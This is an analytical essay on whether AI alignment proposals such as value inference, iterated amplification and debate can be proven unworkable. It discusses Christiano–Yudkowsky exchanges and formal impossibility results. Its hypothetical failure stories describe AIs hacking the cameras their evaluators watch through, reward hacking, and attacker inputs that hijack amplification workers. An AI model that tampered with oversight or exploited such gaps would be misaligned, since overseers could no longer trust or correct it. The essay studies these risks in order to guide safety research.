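More observation would not rule out the degenerate splits. The host could offer Ana cake when nobody else is there, or when she has just finished a diet. This might separate the first two explanations, if one already assumes that Ana is roughly sensible. But Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the machine already knows π in full, so it can predict what Ana would do in all these situations, and the degenerate splits still fit. If she accepts cake when she is alone, then doing so is part of her routine under one split, and the worst thing she could have done under another. For any reward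 function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces Ana's behaviour.

Acting on the wrong reward function could have very bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues about how far a policy can fall short of the best possible one. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible for any policy under any reward function. Ana's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, so the machine can't rule out that one.

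Results like this are common in machine learning, and the usual escape is to prefer simpler hypotheses. The degenerate explanations sound contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any split that fits Ana can generate her policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A program for the split therefore becomes a program for π with a few more instructions, so no split that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But the degenerate splits are also only a few instructions longer than π. The routine, for example, just says "do π". If K is the length of the shortest program, then for every split (p, R) that fits,

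K(degenerate split) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small allowance for the extra instructions. For example, if the shortest program for Ana's behaviour were a million bits long and each set of extra instructions took 200 bits, every split would need at least 999,800 bits, and the routine would need at most 1,000,200. Simplicity could not rule it out.

The same argument shows that we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what Ana wants from its exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct split, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer.

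The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 encodes the correct split, but they would already have to know the correct split. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much, since the degenerate splits can run almost as fast as π.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct split is more complex than the degenerate ones, which would mean that simplicity favours the wrong answers. They argue that a correct split has to contain exact information about each of a person's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures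 also disagree about which behaviour is rational, which suggests that a judgement about rationality adds information that isn't in the behaviour. These are good reasons to believe the conjecture, but the impossibility result doesn't depend on it, because simplicity fails to pick the right split even if that split is as simple as any other.

The theorem does well on the second and third checks. Perfect knowledge of π is unrealistic, but it makes the machine's task easier. The property also matters. Even if a helpful machine needs only a rough idea of what people want, a method that can't distinguish a reward from its opposite doesn't provide one.

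The first check is which methods the theorem covers. It applies to methods that use only behaviour and a preference for simplicity, but practical methods also rely on assumptions about how people choose. A common assumption is that people mostly pick what they prefer, with random errors. Learning from human feedback usually relies on a version of this, treating the output a person picks as probably the one they like better. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, since they define what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and no amount of observation can establish them.

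Inference becomes possible again with a strong enough assumption. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) says that anyone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward. But a planner that ignores the reward gives no information about it, so Ana's planner has to be one that would produce different behaviour if she wanted different things. Even then, some differences between rewards may not matter, such as doubling every score.

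A false assumption can be worse than none. Suppose that Ana loves cake but is too shy to accept it, and the machine assumes that, apart from random slips, she chooses what she likes. After five hundred refusals, it will assign a probability close to 1 to her disliking cake. More data makes the mistake worse, because her error is systematic rather than random.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe how information about an agent's reasoning could help someone infer what it wants. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, and calls. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently, as if he had it. Alice may want his money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will beat her. She calls in both cases, but for different reasons. Someone who could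 read the algorithm in her head might see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence to estimate her chances. They would first have to know what the parts of the algorithm represented, which is much harder for a brain than for a program with descriptively named variables.

People also infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. So the theorem justifies a non-starter claim about a machine that starts with no such assumptions. For preference inference in general, it leaves f well above zero and gives researchers the more specific task of finding assumptions that are true enough to rely on.

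### Checking every program and building one

Another argument is that alignment must fail because no procedure can determine whether a program is aligned. It starts from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

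Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume there is a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and approves or rejects the output. An AI is aligned if the judge approves its output for every possible input. If an infallible checker could determine from any AI's code whether that AI was aligned, a programmer could write an AI that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. This AI would produce an output the judge rejects if the verdict was "aligned", and only outputs the judge approves if the verdict was "misaligned". The checker would be wrong either way, so no infallible checker can exist.

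But people who want an aligned AI don't have to write the program that defeats the checker. The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't show that every program, or even any useful program, is impossible to verify. For example, a one-line program that answers every request with "I can't help with that" is aligned according to any judge that accepts refusals, and you can prove this by reading it.

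Melo and colleagues give a more useful construction, which works with any model that always finishes its computation. The system runs the judge on each of the model's outputs before releasing it. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead releases a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system releases therefore passes, whichever model it uses. The system needs extra computation, and it is less useful whenever the stock answer replaces a good one.

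The model has to finish because a judge cannot inspect an output that never arrives. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes because it involves a fixed number of operations. But an AI agent is typically a language model that runs in a loop until it produces a signal that it is done, which might never happen. Melo and colleagues therefore propose adding a counter or some other mechanism that would force the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. No input could bring it out of that state.

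Melo and colleagues argue that once an AI is sure to halt, its alignment becomes decidable. This is true if there are finitely many inputs, because one can try them all, but in practice there are usually too many. A prompt of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10²⁴⁰. Melo and colleagues suggest that a manageable system should have at most about 2⁸⁰ states.

If there is no limit on the inputs, knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to make a general test of its alignment possible. For any program A, we can write a second program that accepts a number n, runs A for n steps, and produces a bad output if and only if A has halted by then. The second program always halts, but it is aligned exactly when A never halts, so a general test of its alignment would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. The filter avoids this difficulty because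 it only has to judge each output, not predict how the model will behave.

The filter depends on having a judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining one is the main practical difficulty. A judge that recognised every harmful output of a system more capable than its developers would already solve much of the alignment problem. A judge that looks at one output at a time could also miss harm that an agent does through a series of harmless-looking steps. The construction counters the claim that Rice's theorem makes provable alignment impossible, but it doesn't make a powerful AI safe.

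Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into an AI's architecture rather than try to impose it afterwards on an arbitrary model. This may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. The theorem is about checking every possible program, while a developer wants to check one trained network, perhaps with a fixed limit on the size of its inputs. The obstacle then is how much computation the check takes, which the theorem doesn't cover.

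Turing's theorem shows that no single algorithm can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. A computer can still make this prediction for many programs, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) claims more than the theorem supports when it describes digital computers as inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them, and treats the halting problem as a fundamental limitation of all artificial agents. It isn't obvious that humans can make the prediction for every program either, so the theorem gives no clear reason to think that machines face a moral limit that people don't.

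### How much communication alignment needs

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) offers a more ambitious result, which he says establishes limits on alignment itself, not just on particular methods. Unlike Rice's theorem, this result concerns the resources alignment requires.

Nayebi models alignment as a conversation between N agents, some people and some AIs, about M objectives such as honesty or privacy. For each objective, there are D possible states of the world, and every state has a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and exchange messages. They succeed if, with high probability, the scores that any two of them expect on each objective differ by at most ε.

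His most general theorem says that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible way of communicating needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, and receive every message without errors. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", and that people will have to choose a smaller set.

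If one person and one AI (N = 2) must agree within 0.01, they need about 27 bits for each objective, ignoring the constant factor that the theorem leaves unspecified. A thousand objectives would take 27,000 bits, which is about a page of text, and a million would take a little over three megabytes. So the theorem isn't much of an obstacle unless the number of objectives is enormous, which it could be if people needed a separate objective for every state of the world. A hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰, and no conversation could cover that many objectives one by one.

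Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible in his model. His algorithm needs at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states and δ is the permitted probability of failure. This upper limit grows with D, but the general lower limit does not. He narrows the gap by proving a lower limit that does grow with D, but only for conversations in which the agents first arrive at a common starting belief in a particular way and no message changes anyone's beliefs too abruptly.

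The results for agents with limited computing power look far worse. In one example, two such agents discuss a single objective with very loose accuracy requirements, and an observer must find their conversation hard to distinguish from one between perfect reasoners. The formula gives a number of steps with more than ten trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the universe has about eighty. But this number is an upper bound on how long one procedure might take, so it doesn't show that every procedure must take that long.

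Another theorem gives a lower bound for limited agents, but only for those who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples. If their beliefs differ about a state that comes up once in a billion samples, they will need around a billion samples to notice. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" when there are very many states. This goes further than the theorem. Sampling may miss a bad state, but whether an AI then exploits it depends on how the AI searches for high scores and on what else its developers do. Nayebi himself recommends that developers look for rare failures deliberately, for example by having testers try to provoke them.

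The general theorem easily passes part of the first check, since it covers every way of communicating. His model is meant to include earlier proposals such as iterated amplification and debate, even though debate has theorems supporting it. But the theorem shows only that hard cases exist, not that the objectives people care about, or the beliefs that they and their AIs start from, are among them.

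Nayebi argues that perfect rationality and noiseless messages are a best case, so real agents can only find agreement harder. This is right about those two premises, but assuming worst-case objectives and beliefs makes agreement look harder than it is likely to be. Human values are probably related, so learning how someone feels about lying tells you something about how they feel about fraud. A language model has also read a great deal of human writing before alignment begins. This doesn't refute the bound, which includes information received at any time, but three megabytes is very little compared with what such a model reads.

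The third check raises more serious doubts. Agreement on every objective is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. An AI that reliably carried out a narrow task and accepted correction might be aligned in the relevant sense while disagreeing with people about much else. An AI could also predict perfectly how people would score every outcome and still not pursue the outcomes they prefer. The theorem also requires every agent to agree with every other, but alignment does not. With ten agents, 45 pairs would have to agree, but if nine AIs each had to agree only with one person, there would be nine pairs.

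Nayebi's discussion is milder than his abstract might suggest. He says his results justify cautious optimism, and that alignment is tractable in principle if people limit the objectives and exploit the structure of each task. He proposes looking for small sets of values that would be enough for safety, such as corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. His theorem is a good argument against specifying an enormous list of unrelated values one at a time, but it gives little reason to think that every version of human feedback or debate would fail to meet a more limited criterion.

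### Von Neumann's proof and Bohm's theory

People can agree that a theorem is valid and still disagree for decades about what it ruled out. In 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables in quantum mechanics. The theory usually gives only the probabilities of different measurement results, and some physicists hoped that further facts, the hidden variables, determined each result in advance.

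In quantum mechanics, the average of a sum of quantities is the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure the quantities at the same time. Von Neumann's proof assumes that this holds for every collection of systems, including a hypothetical one in which hidden variables fix all the results. For example, measuring an electron's spin in one direction gives +1 or −1 in suitable units, and so does measuring it at right angles to that direction. Measuring the quantity that corresponds to the sum of the two gives +√2 or −√2. If the results were fixed in advance and had to add up, the sum could only be −2, 0 or 2, so hidden variables that satisfy this assumption are impossible.

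In 1952, the physicist David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that gives the same predictions as quantum mechanics. In it, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their movement. Measuring other quantities doesn't just reveal values that were already there. For example, a particle in a box can be at rest, but measuring its momentum changes the wave and sets the particle moving, so the result is one of two opposite, nonzero values. Because each result depends partly on the measuring apparatus, results from different apparatus need not add up in the way von Neumann required.

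The physicist John Bell made this criticism in 1966. He argued that von Neumann's proof ruled out hidden variables only because it arbitrarily assumed a relation between the results of two measurements when only one of them could actually take place. The predictions of quantum mechanics didn't rule them out. In a later interview, Bell called the proof "not merely false but foolish". Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, was almost as harsh, and noted that the philosopher Grete Hermann had pointed out the problem in 1935 and that people seemed to have ignored her.

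Some philosophers of physics think Bell attacked a claim von Neumann hadn't made. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, observes that von Neumann understood the difficulty with sums. His example was the energy of an electron in an atom, which physicists find from the light the atom gives off, not by measuring the electron's position and momentum and adding two contributions. On Bub's reading, von Neumann showed that hidden variables cannot fix the values of physical quantities if those quantities are related in the way quantum mechanics says. A hidden-variable theory would have to get its probabilities in some other way, as Bohm's theory does.

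Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, agrees, and points out that von Neumann had said only that hidden variables would require changing the theory "in essential respects". He also disputes the usual story that the proof misled a generation of physicists. According to Dieks, leading physicists of the 1950s recognised that Bohm's theory departed from quantum mechanics exactly where von Neumann's result required it to. If so, the case is weaker evidence that impossibility proofs stop good research than people often suppose.

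Mermin wasn't persuaded. In a note added to his article in 2018, he replied that a hidden-variable theory can violate one of von Neumann's assumptions without necessarily undermining the rest of quantum mechanics, and that von Neumann failed to say so. He and Rüdiger Schack argue this at length in *Homer nodded* (2018), which calls the omission a surprising oversight. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how much von Neumann claimed and how much is lost by giving up his premise. Neither side thinks he proved that every hidden-variable theory must fail. A physicist who wanted to build one in 1932 would have done well to ask which of von Neumann's premises it could do without.

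## Arguing without a proof that every version will fail

Most people who call an alignment approach a non-starter have an informal argument, not a proof like those in the previous section. The argument still has to give readers good reason to think that no version of the approach will get around some problem.

In 2018, Christiano asked for arguments like this about his own work, offering $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that his preferred approach was doomed. The approach centred on iterated amplification, in which stronger AIs learn to imitate teams that split up a hard task. Many people favoured this or something similar, so he wanted to find any dealbreakers early enough to change or abandon the plan.

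### What the prize asked for and what won

Christiano had already admitted that his plan had a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces, so pointing out another gap would not tell him much. A convincing entry had to take a possible problem and argue about all of its potential solutions at once. A commenter asked how anyone could do this. Someone might define the problem formally and prove that it has no solution, but it might have one under a different definition that is just as faithful to the original problem.

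Christiano agreed, and doubted that a mathematical proof would convince anyone on its own, though it might help as part of an argument. He wanted an informal argument for an informal conclusion, that "we won't be able to find a way around this problem". He compared this to cryptography, where a cipher is useful if nobody will find a practical attack, even though a lucky attacker could always guess the key. The conclusion he wanted is slightly weaker than the non-starter claim, because there might be a solution that nobody could find. But if people would fail however hard they looked, extra effort is pointless either way.

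Wei Dai won $5,000 for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Christiano expected the first AI in the series to learn corrigibility from a human, but not to know what people value. Later AIs would inherit that corrigibility and become capable enough to learn a user's values. If a person who sees only a fragment of each task can't teach corrigibility, the later AIs won't inherit it.

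A user called eric_langlois won $3,000 for arguing that one version of amplification might not be secure. This version shows each worker only a small part of the input, which gives malicious text little chance to corrupt any of them. But any system that can answer general questions can probably carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. An attacker might find an input that makes the workers run the attacker's program together, even though each worker's step looks innocent. Hackers already do this to ordinary software by stringing together fragments of its own code. Limiting what each worker sees could even make such an input harder to notice.

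The remaining $2,000 went to a user called William_S for clearly explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic. Christiano counted this as clarification, not a new observation.

None of the winners had to show that amplification was doomed, because the rules also allowed entrants to explore a reason it might be. In the comment that won the $3,000, eric_langlois said their main concern was that they couldn't see how amplification helped with alignment more than other designs would, and that this was not a fatal flaw. Christiano said the entries had clarified his thinking, and he didn't describe any of them as a dealbreaker. The security argument has the right form for showing that amplification is a non-starter, since it applies to every version that can answer general questions. But someone making that argument would also have to show that attackers could find the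 harmful inputs often enough to matter.

Another commenter proposed a dilemma in which amplification could be aligned or match the best performance, but not both. Skilled translators can't explain every step behind a good translation, so splitting the work into very small pieces may lose their skill. Using larger pieces may lose the protection against malicious inputs. Christiano was using a narrower criterion for success. He replied that he was only trying to compete with particular techniques, mainly reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards by trial and error. Copying human expertise raised different problems, which his criterion left out. The commenter wondered whether this was cheating, since it seemed to let aligned AIs use techniques that their competitors weren't allowed to use.

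### Yudkowsky's objection to amplification

Yudkowsky wrote a broader critique of amplification in March 2018, and MIRI published it with Christiano's replies. He complained that the proposal left too much open, such as how clever the workers are, how long each one runs, and how exactly the AI imitates them. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano's answer seemed to him to make another one worse. His overall objection was that he saw no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" on which the scheme works. He also warned that he might be criticising his own misunderstanding of the proposal.

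One difficulty was how good intentions in the parts would produce good intentions in the whole. Yudkowsky borrowed the philosopher John Searle's example of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. If the system orders a meal in Chinese, the man can't make it order what he likes. Similarly, thousands of well-meaning workers, each living for a day and seeing one small piece of a project, might not be able to tell whether the project was good or evil.

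Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific processes that search for ways to score well on the wrong objective. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat.

Yudkowsky also named a task that he thought the scheme could not do. He imagined workers who start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. He couldn't see how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus, unless they were operating a larger AI that they didn't understand. Christiano proposed settling the question with experiments on simpler tasks, since inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. The much greater mathematical ability of today's models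 doesn't settle it, because their developers didn't build them out of workers who each think for a day.

The most important difficulty may be with imitation. Yudkowsky liked the idea of an AI that copies a good person exactly, because its outputs would have the same properties as the person's and no others. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it's much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. However, an exact imitator would need all of the person's abilities as well as its own, so Yudkowsky expected it to be a superintelligence. Developers would then have to align a superintelligence before they could use the method that was meant to align one. A cruder imitator would be safer to build, but might not preserve the person's good intentions.

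We can express this as two limits on D, Yudkowsky's symbol for how imperfect the imitation is. Let D₁ be the smallest imperfection that an AI can achieve while it is still weak enough to be safe, and let D₂ be the largest imperfection that preserves the person's good intentions. The scheme needs

D₁ ≤ D ≤ D₂,

which is impossible if D₁ is greater than D₂. Yudkowsky gave reasons to fear that it is, but he didn't estimate either number.

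Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible. He hoped in effect to raise D₂, using two other methods to make sure that the imitators weren't optimising for anything harmful. They might then make many mistakes without becoming misaligned. The first method was informed oversight, in which a smarter AI uses information about a weaker AI's thinking to detect bad side effects of its actions. The second was reliability, which meant finding the situations where an AI was especially likely to behave badly, or showing that it wouldn't behave badly. He thought both were hard, and said he would be largely convinced that he was doomed if persuaded that either was impossible. Anyone who wants to show that his approach cannot work should therefore argue against informed oversight or reliability rather than exact imitation.

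Yudkowsky argued more successfully against a different component. Christiano had once suggested training a million different predictors of human behaviour, hoping that at least one would be honest, and testing them against real people whenever they disagreed. Suppose a dishonest predictor gives a harmful false message a one-in-a-million chance. It must take that probability from the other possible messages, so each test against a real person multiplies its odds by only 0.999999. A million tests multiply them by about 0.37, and it takes seven million to reduce them by a factor of a thousand. Each test uses a day of someone's thinking. Since a few of the million predictors would get lucky, Yudkowsky estimated that 14 million tests would be needed, perhaps for every bad predictor. Running so many predictors would also make the system a million times slower.

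Christiano thought that clever mathematics could greatly reduce the number of tests, but he agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and that even a tenfold slowdown would leave an approach almost totally doomed. By then he was already pessimistic about the predictors. They were one of three possible ways he had suggested to make an AI reliable, so he could give them up without giving up amplification.

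Yudkowsky concluded from his objections that amplification was "fundamentally just not a way" to get an aligned and powerful AGI unless one already has an aligned superintelligence. He contrasted this with saying that the scheme needed further insights. This sounds like a non-starter claim, but he immediately asked who knows what further insights might bring. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use, partly because he thought the idea of trustworthy imitation might eventually prove vital. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were legitimate but felt he was making continuous progress on them.

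The proposal in this exchange seems unfinished rather than impossible. If every answer makes another problem worse, that is some evidence that the requirements conflict, but we would also expect it if the author hadn't yet chosen between several possible components. To show that the requirements conflict, a critic would have to explain why any change that satisfies one must violate another, for example by proving that D₁ is greater than D₂.

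### Ruling out methods with failure stories

Christiano's confidence in amplification fell gradually. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he says that until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018, around the time of the prize, he thought it needed more fundamental ingredients. Even in 2021, he didn't think it was very obvious that the approach couldn't work, and he didn't think anyone had written up a clean argument against it.

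By then he had a more systematic way of finding such arguments. He proposes an algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or is too expensive to compete. If he finds such a story, he looks for an algorithm that avoids the problem. If he can't find one, he adds details to the algorithm, which makes it easier to see how it could fail. He starts with plain human feedback and rejects it because an AI might tamper with the cameras its evaluators watch through.

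Amplification gives the evaluators AI assistants who can point out consequences they would have missed. In one story of how this fails, an AI watches many videos and learns a model of the world that can also predict things no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. Finding that model took an enormous search, which the assistants can't repeat or divide among themselves. People who refuse to use the model fall behind competitors who do. But if they use it, the AI may choose a plan in which unseen computers eventually hack the cameras, and the assistants can't find out.

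Imitative generalisation was his attempt to fix this. Training would search only for models of the world that people could understand with help from assistants, and would choose one that they found plausible and could use to predict the videos. They could then use the same model to work out whether someone had hacked the cameras.

Christiano's failure story for this is stranger. Suppose the search finds a model that describes the world as atoms and predicts the videos by reading them off the simulated atoms. The model contains no information about which atoms make up a person or a camera. Adding, say, 1,000 bits of that information would make the model longer, and therefore less plausible to begin with, without improving its predictions, so the search will leave it out. The evaluators will then have a perfectly accurate description of the world but won't be able to tell from it whether anyone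 is tampering with the cameras.

Christiano found this story inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of every atom in a situation that includes the computer itself. The AI would have to use some simplified concepts. But these could still be at a lower level than human concepts, or just alien. Imitative generalisation would then have the same problem, because translating the concepts into human terms would still take extra work and predict nothing new. He concluded that this version of the story probably could happen, and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

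Some of these stories will never come true. Christiano allows exotic ones because he wants an algorithm that works whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. One plausible story is enough to rule out a method by this standard, but the method may still work in practice. He says a colleague at OpenAI was less worried about the problems with amplification, partly because the colleague wanted something good enough to work in practice.

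Christiano is more optimistic about practice than this method might suggest. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that egregious misalignment is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody can yet sketch a system that avoids it. Christiano replied that the new alignment techniques he hoped for might remove 25–50% of the total risk. But he said more of their disagreement came from his belief that "winging it" would probably work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. Someone can therefore believe that every known method fails in the worst case and still expect things to go well.

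His separate estimate of a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story depends heavily on intuition. He says that the problem seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and that theoretical problems surprisingly often end with either a solution or a clear explanation of why there isn't one. If every algorithm fails, he hopes to combine the failure stories into one about why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a victory. He admits that the problem is much less precise than mathematical problems, and that one of his biggest concerns is whether it can be solved at all.

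In 2021, Christiano thought an algorithm with no known failure story was still a long way off. In 2022 his organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was working on eliciting latent knowledge, the attempt to train a system to report what another system knows. ARC was trying to write algorithms for this using heuristic arguments, which estimate a model's behaviour without proving the estimates correct. Its researchers looked for cases where the algorithms did the wrong thing, and for reasons why heuristic arguments with the right properties might not exist. By then Christiano had given up on plain human feedback, amplification without new ingredients, and the simplest form of imitative generalisation as solutions for the worst case.

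### Obstacles that are hard to describe

Christiano's method only works on problems that someone can turn into a story. He and John Wentworth argued about this in 2022, in the comments on Soares's review of alignment plans. The review objected that most of the plans would not survive a sharp left turn, which Christiano found too vague to use. He thinks researchers should work on the hardest concrete difficulties they can find, and shouldn't become too pessimistic about a direction until they can see fairly concretely where it gets stuck.

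Christiano had tried to make the sharp left turn concrete himself. He listed four ways in which an AI might gain abilities that don't come directly from training. It might search internally for good plans or hypotheses. Patterns of thought inside it might compete, so that those best at gaining influence come to dominate. It might work out how to think better. Or it might use new algorithms that have their own alignment problems. He thought some of these were real problems, but none seemed to be a dealbreaker. For example, if an AI were aligned when it started to improve its own thinking, it would also want to stay aligned, and would treat the risk of losing its goals as a problem to solve.

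Wentworth replied that this approach assumes that describing the problem faithfully and concretely isn't the hard part, and automatically fails whenever it is. In his experience, researchers who look at several plans soon notice similar bottlenecks recurring. He thinks they should try to work out what the failures have in common, and meanwhile ignore most plans that don't address it. He said that refusing to consider evidence that nobody knows how to formalise is like claiming to have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large trial is finished.

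Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant examples of how the difficulty makes particular plans fail, not a formal argument. He wanted them from a critic who would reconsider if the examples turned out to be wrong. He agreed that one can learn about a general obstacle by noticing what many failures have in common. But he didn't think anyone had discovered the sharp left turn that way, because existing plans fail for more basic reasons that people can already describe. Wentworth had also complained that Christiano's way of working would ignore problems nobody has thought of yet, and called this the opposite of a security mindset. Christiano compared the complaint to a sceptic telling a cryptographer who is fixing a known attack that the real difficulty is that security is hard, though he admitted the analogy was unfair to Wentworth.

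Another commenter showed that it might be possible to give Christiano what he wanted. They imagined a language model whose parameters no longer change, but which can record its ideas, test them, and write itself better instructions, perhaps in a code of its own. Together, the model and its notes could become much more capable without further training, while the system meant to report what they know stays the same. The commenter didn't claim this was especially likely, but it gives a researcher something to check, such as whether the reporting system can read the notes.

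Wentworth is right that vague evidence is still evidence. If ten plans fail in ways that feel similar, an eleventh plan of the same kind probably deserves less attention, even if nobody can say exactly why. This is a reason for pessimism, and may be enough to decide what to work on next. It is a much weaker reason to think that no version can work, because if nobody can describe the obstacle, nobody can tell whether a new version would avoid it.

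The computer scientist Nancy Lynch, who proved many impossibility results about networks of computers, advises people in this position to alternate between trying to prove that a problem can't be solved and looking for an algorithm that solves it, switching whenever they get stuck. Her intuitions about which way a result would go were wrong about half the time. The reason one algorithm fails may apply to all of them, and a gap in an impossibility proof may suggest an algorithm that works.

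Something similar happened to her own group. They had proved that a certain kind of protocol can't deliver messages reliably over an unreliable network if it has only a finite set of labels for its packets. The proof assumed a limit on how many packets a message needs when everything goes well. They were trying to prove the result without this assumption when other researchers found a protocol that works. It isn't practical, because it needs more and more packets for each later message, but it showed that the technical-sounding assumption was essential.

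A critic of an alignment approach could follow the same advice by seriously trying to build a version that works. A critic who only looks for flaws may find one in every version without learning whether it is the same flaw each time, or whether a small change would remove it.

### Signs of a strong informal argument

A strong argument identifies something that every version of the approach has in common. Lynch says that all the proofs in her field depend on one idea, that a computer that receives the same information in two situations will do the same thing in both. Yudkowsky's objection about well-meaning workers would be much stronger if someone could show that every worker in amplification sees exactly the same thing whether the whole project is good or harmful. Their good intentions then couldn't make any difference, however many workers there were. Defenders would also know what they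 need to change. At least one worker would have to see something that differs between the two cases, such as an honest summary of the project that the worker can understand.

An argument can also be too general. Rohin Shah suggested a failure story that seems to apply to any algorithm. However carefully its designers work, they will overlook some possible circumstances, and the AI may have learned a rule that fails in one of them, as people's habits also do in unfamiliar circumstances. Without more detail, this story gives no reason to prefer one approach to another. Christiano treats it as a starting point, then asks what the rule is and why its failure would lead the AI to kill people. Sometimes the answers contradict each other, which rules the story out. He admits that deciding when a story has enough detail takes judgement, and Shah doubted that he could apply the method himself.

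A good argument should also predict where new versions will fail. Christiano's story about unseen computers implies that amplification will fail when an AI's knowledge comes from a search that assistants can't divide into pieces. He applies the same story to debate, because the debaters can't divide the search either. Researchers could test this by having an AI learn a language from a large body of text and checking whether assistants who don't know the language can find out what the AI has learned. Ideally, the critic makes the prediction before seeing the new version, since a determined critic can find fault with almost any proposal.

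Finally, an argument that an approach will fail should survive attempts to repair the approach, preferably by people who want it to succeed. Christiano had good reason to want imitative generalisation to work. He found a mistake in his story about atoms, but the same problem remained after he removed the mistake, which made the story more convincing. Critics can also keep repairing their arguments indefinitely, though. If a critic needs a completely different reason for failure each time someone fixes the last problem, the earlier arguments do little to support the latest.

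## Showing that an approach can work

A single working version of an approach refutes the claim that the approach can't work, but only for the success criterion it meets and the conditions it works under. For example, a method that makes a chatbot honest about arithmetic would refute the claim that training can't make an AI honest about anything, but not the claim that training can't make an AI honest about plans that people can't evaluate.

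The table orders possibility proofs by how close they get to the systems that critics worry about.

| Evidence | Claim it can refute | What a critic can still say |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem in an idealised model | The goal is out of reach even in principle | Real systems don't satisfy the premises |
| A toy system | The idea never works outside a proof | It works only because the task is so simple |
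| A present-day AI model | The method fails on real AI models, or nobody could afford to use it | More capable models will behave differently |
| A system of the kind the critic fears | No version works on such a system | It might still fail on the next one |

The order is rough. A theorem can cover agents of unlimited ability, unlike any experiment on today's models, but it applies only where its premises hold.

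Debate between AI systems is a useful example because researchers have studied it with theorems, a toy system and current models. Nobody has tested it on the kind of superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, but neither has to lie, since both may defend the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

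Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport problem or its solution, or compare every feature of the two places. If both agents always choose their best reply, this one line of argument is evidence about all the arguments they could have had. Similarly, a novice can learn something about who made the better opening move from a single game between two strong Go players.

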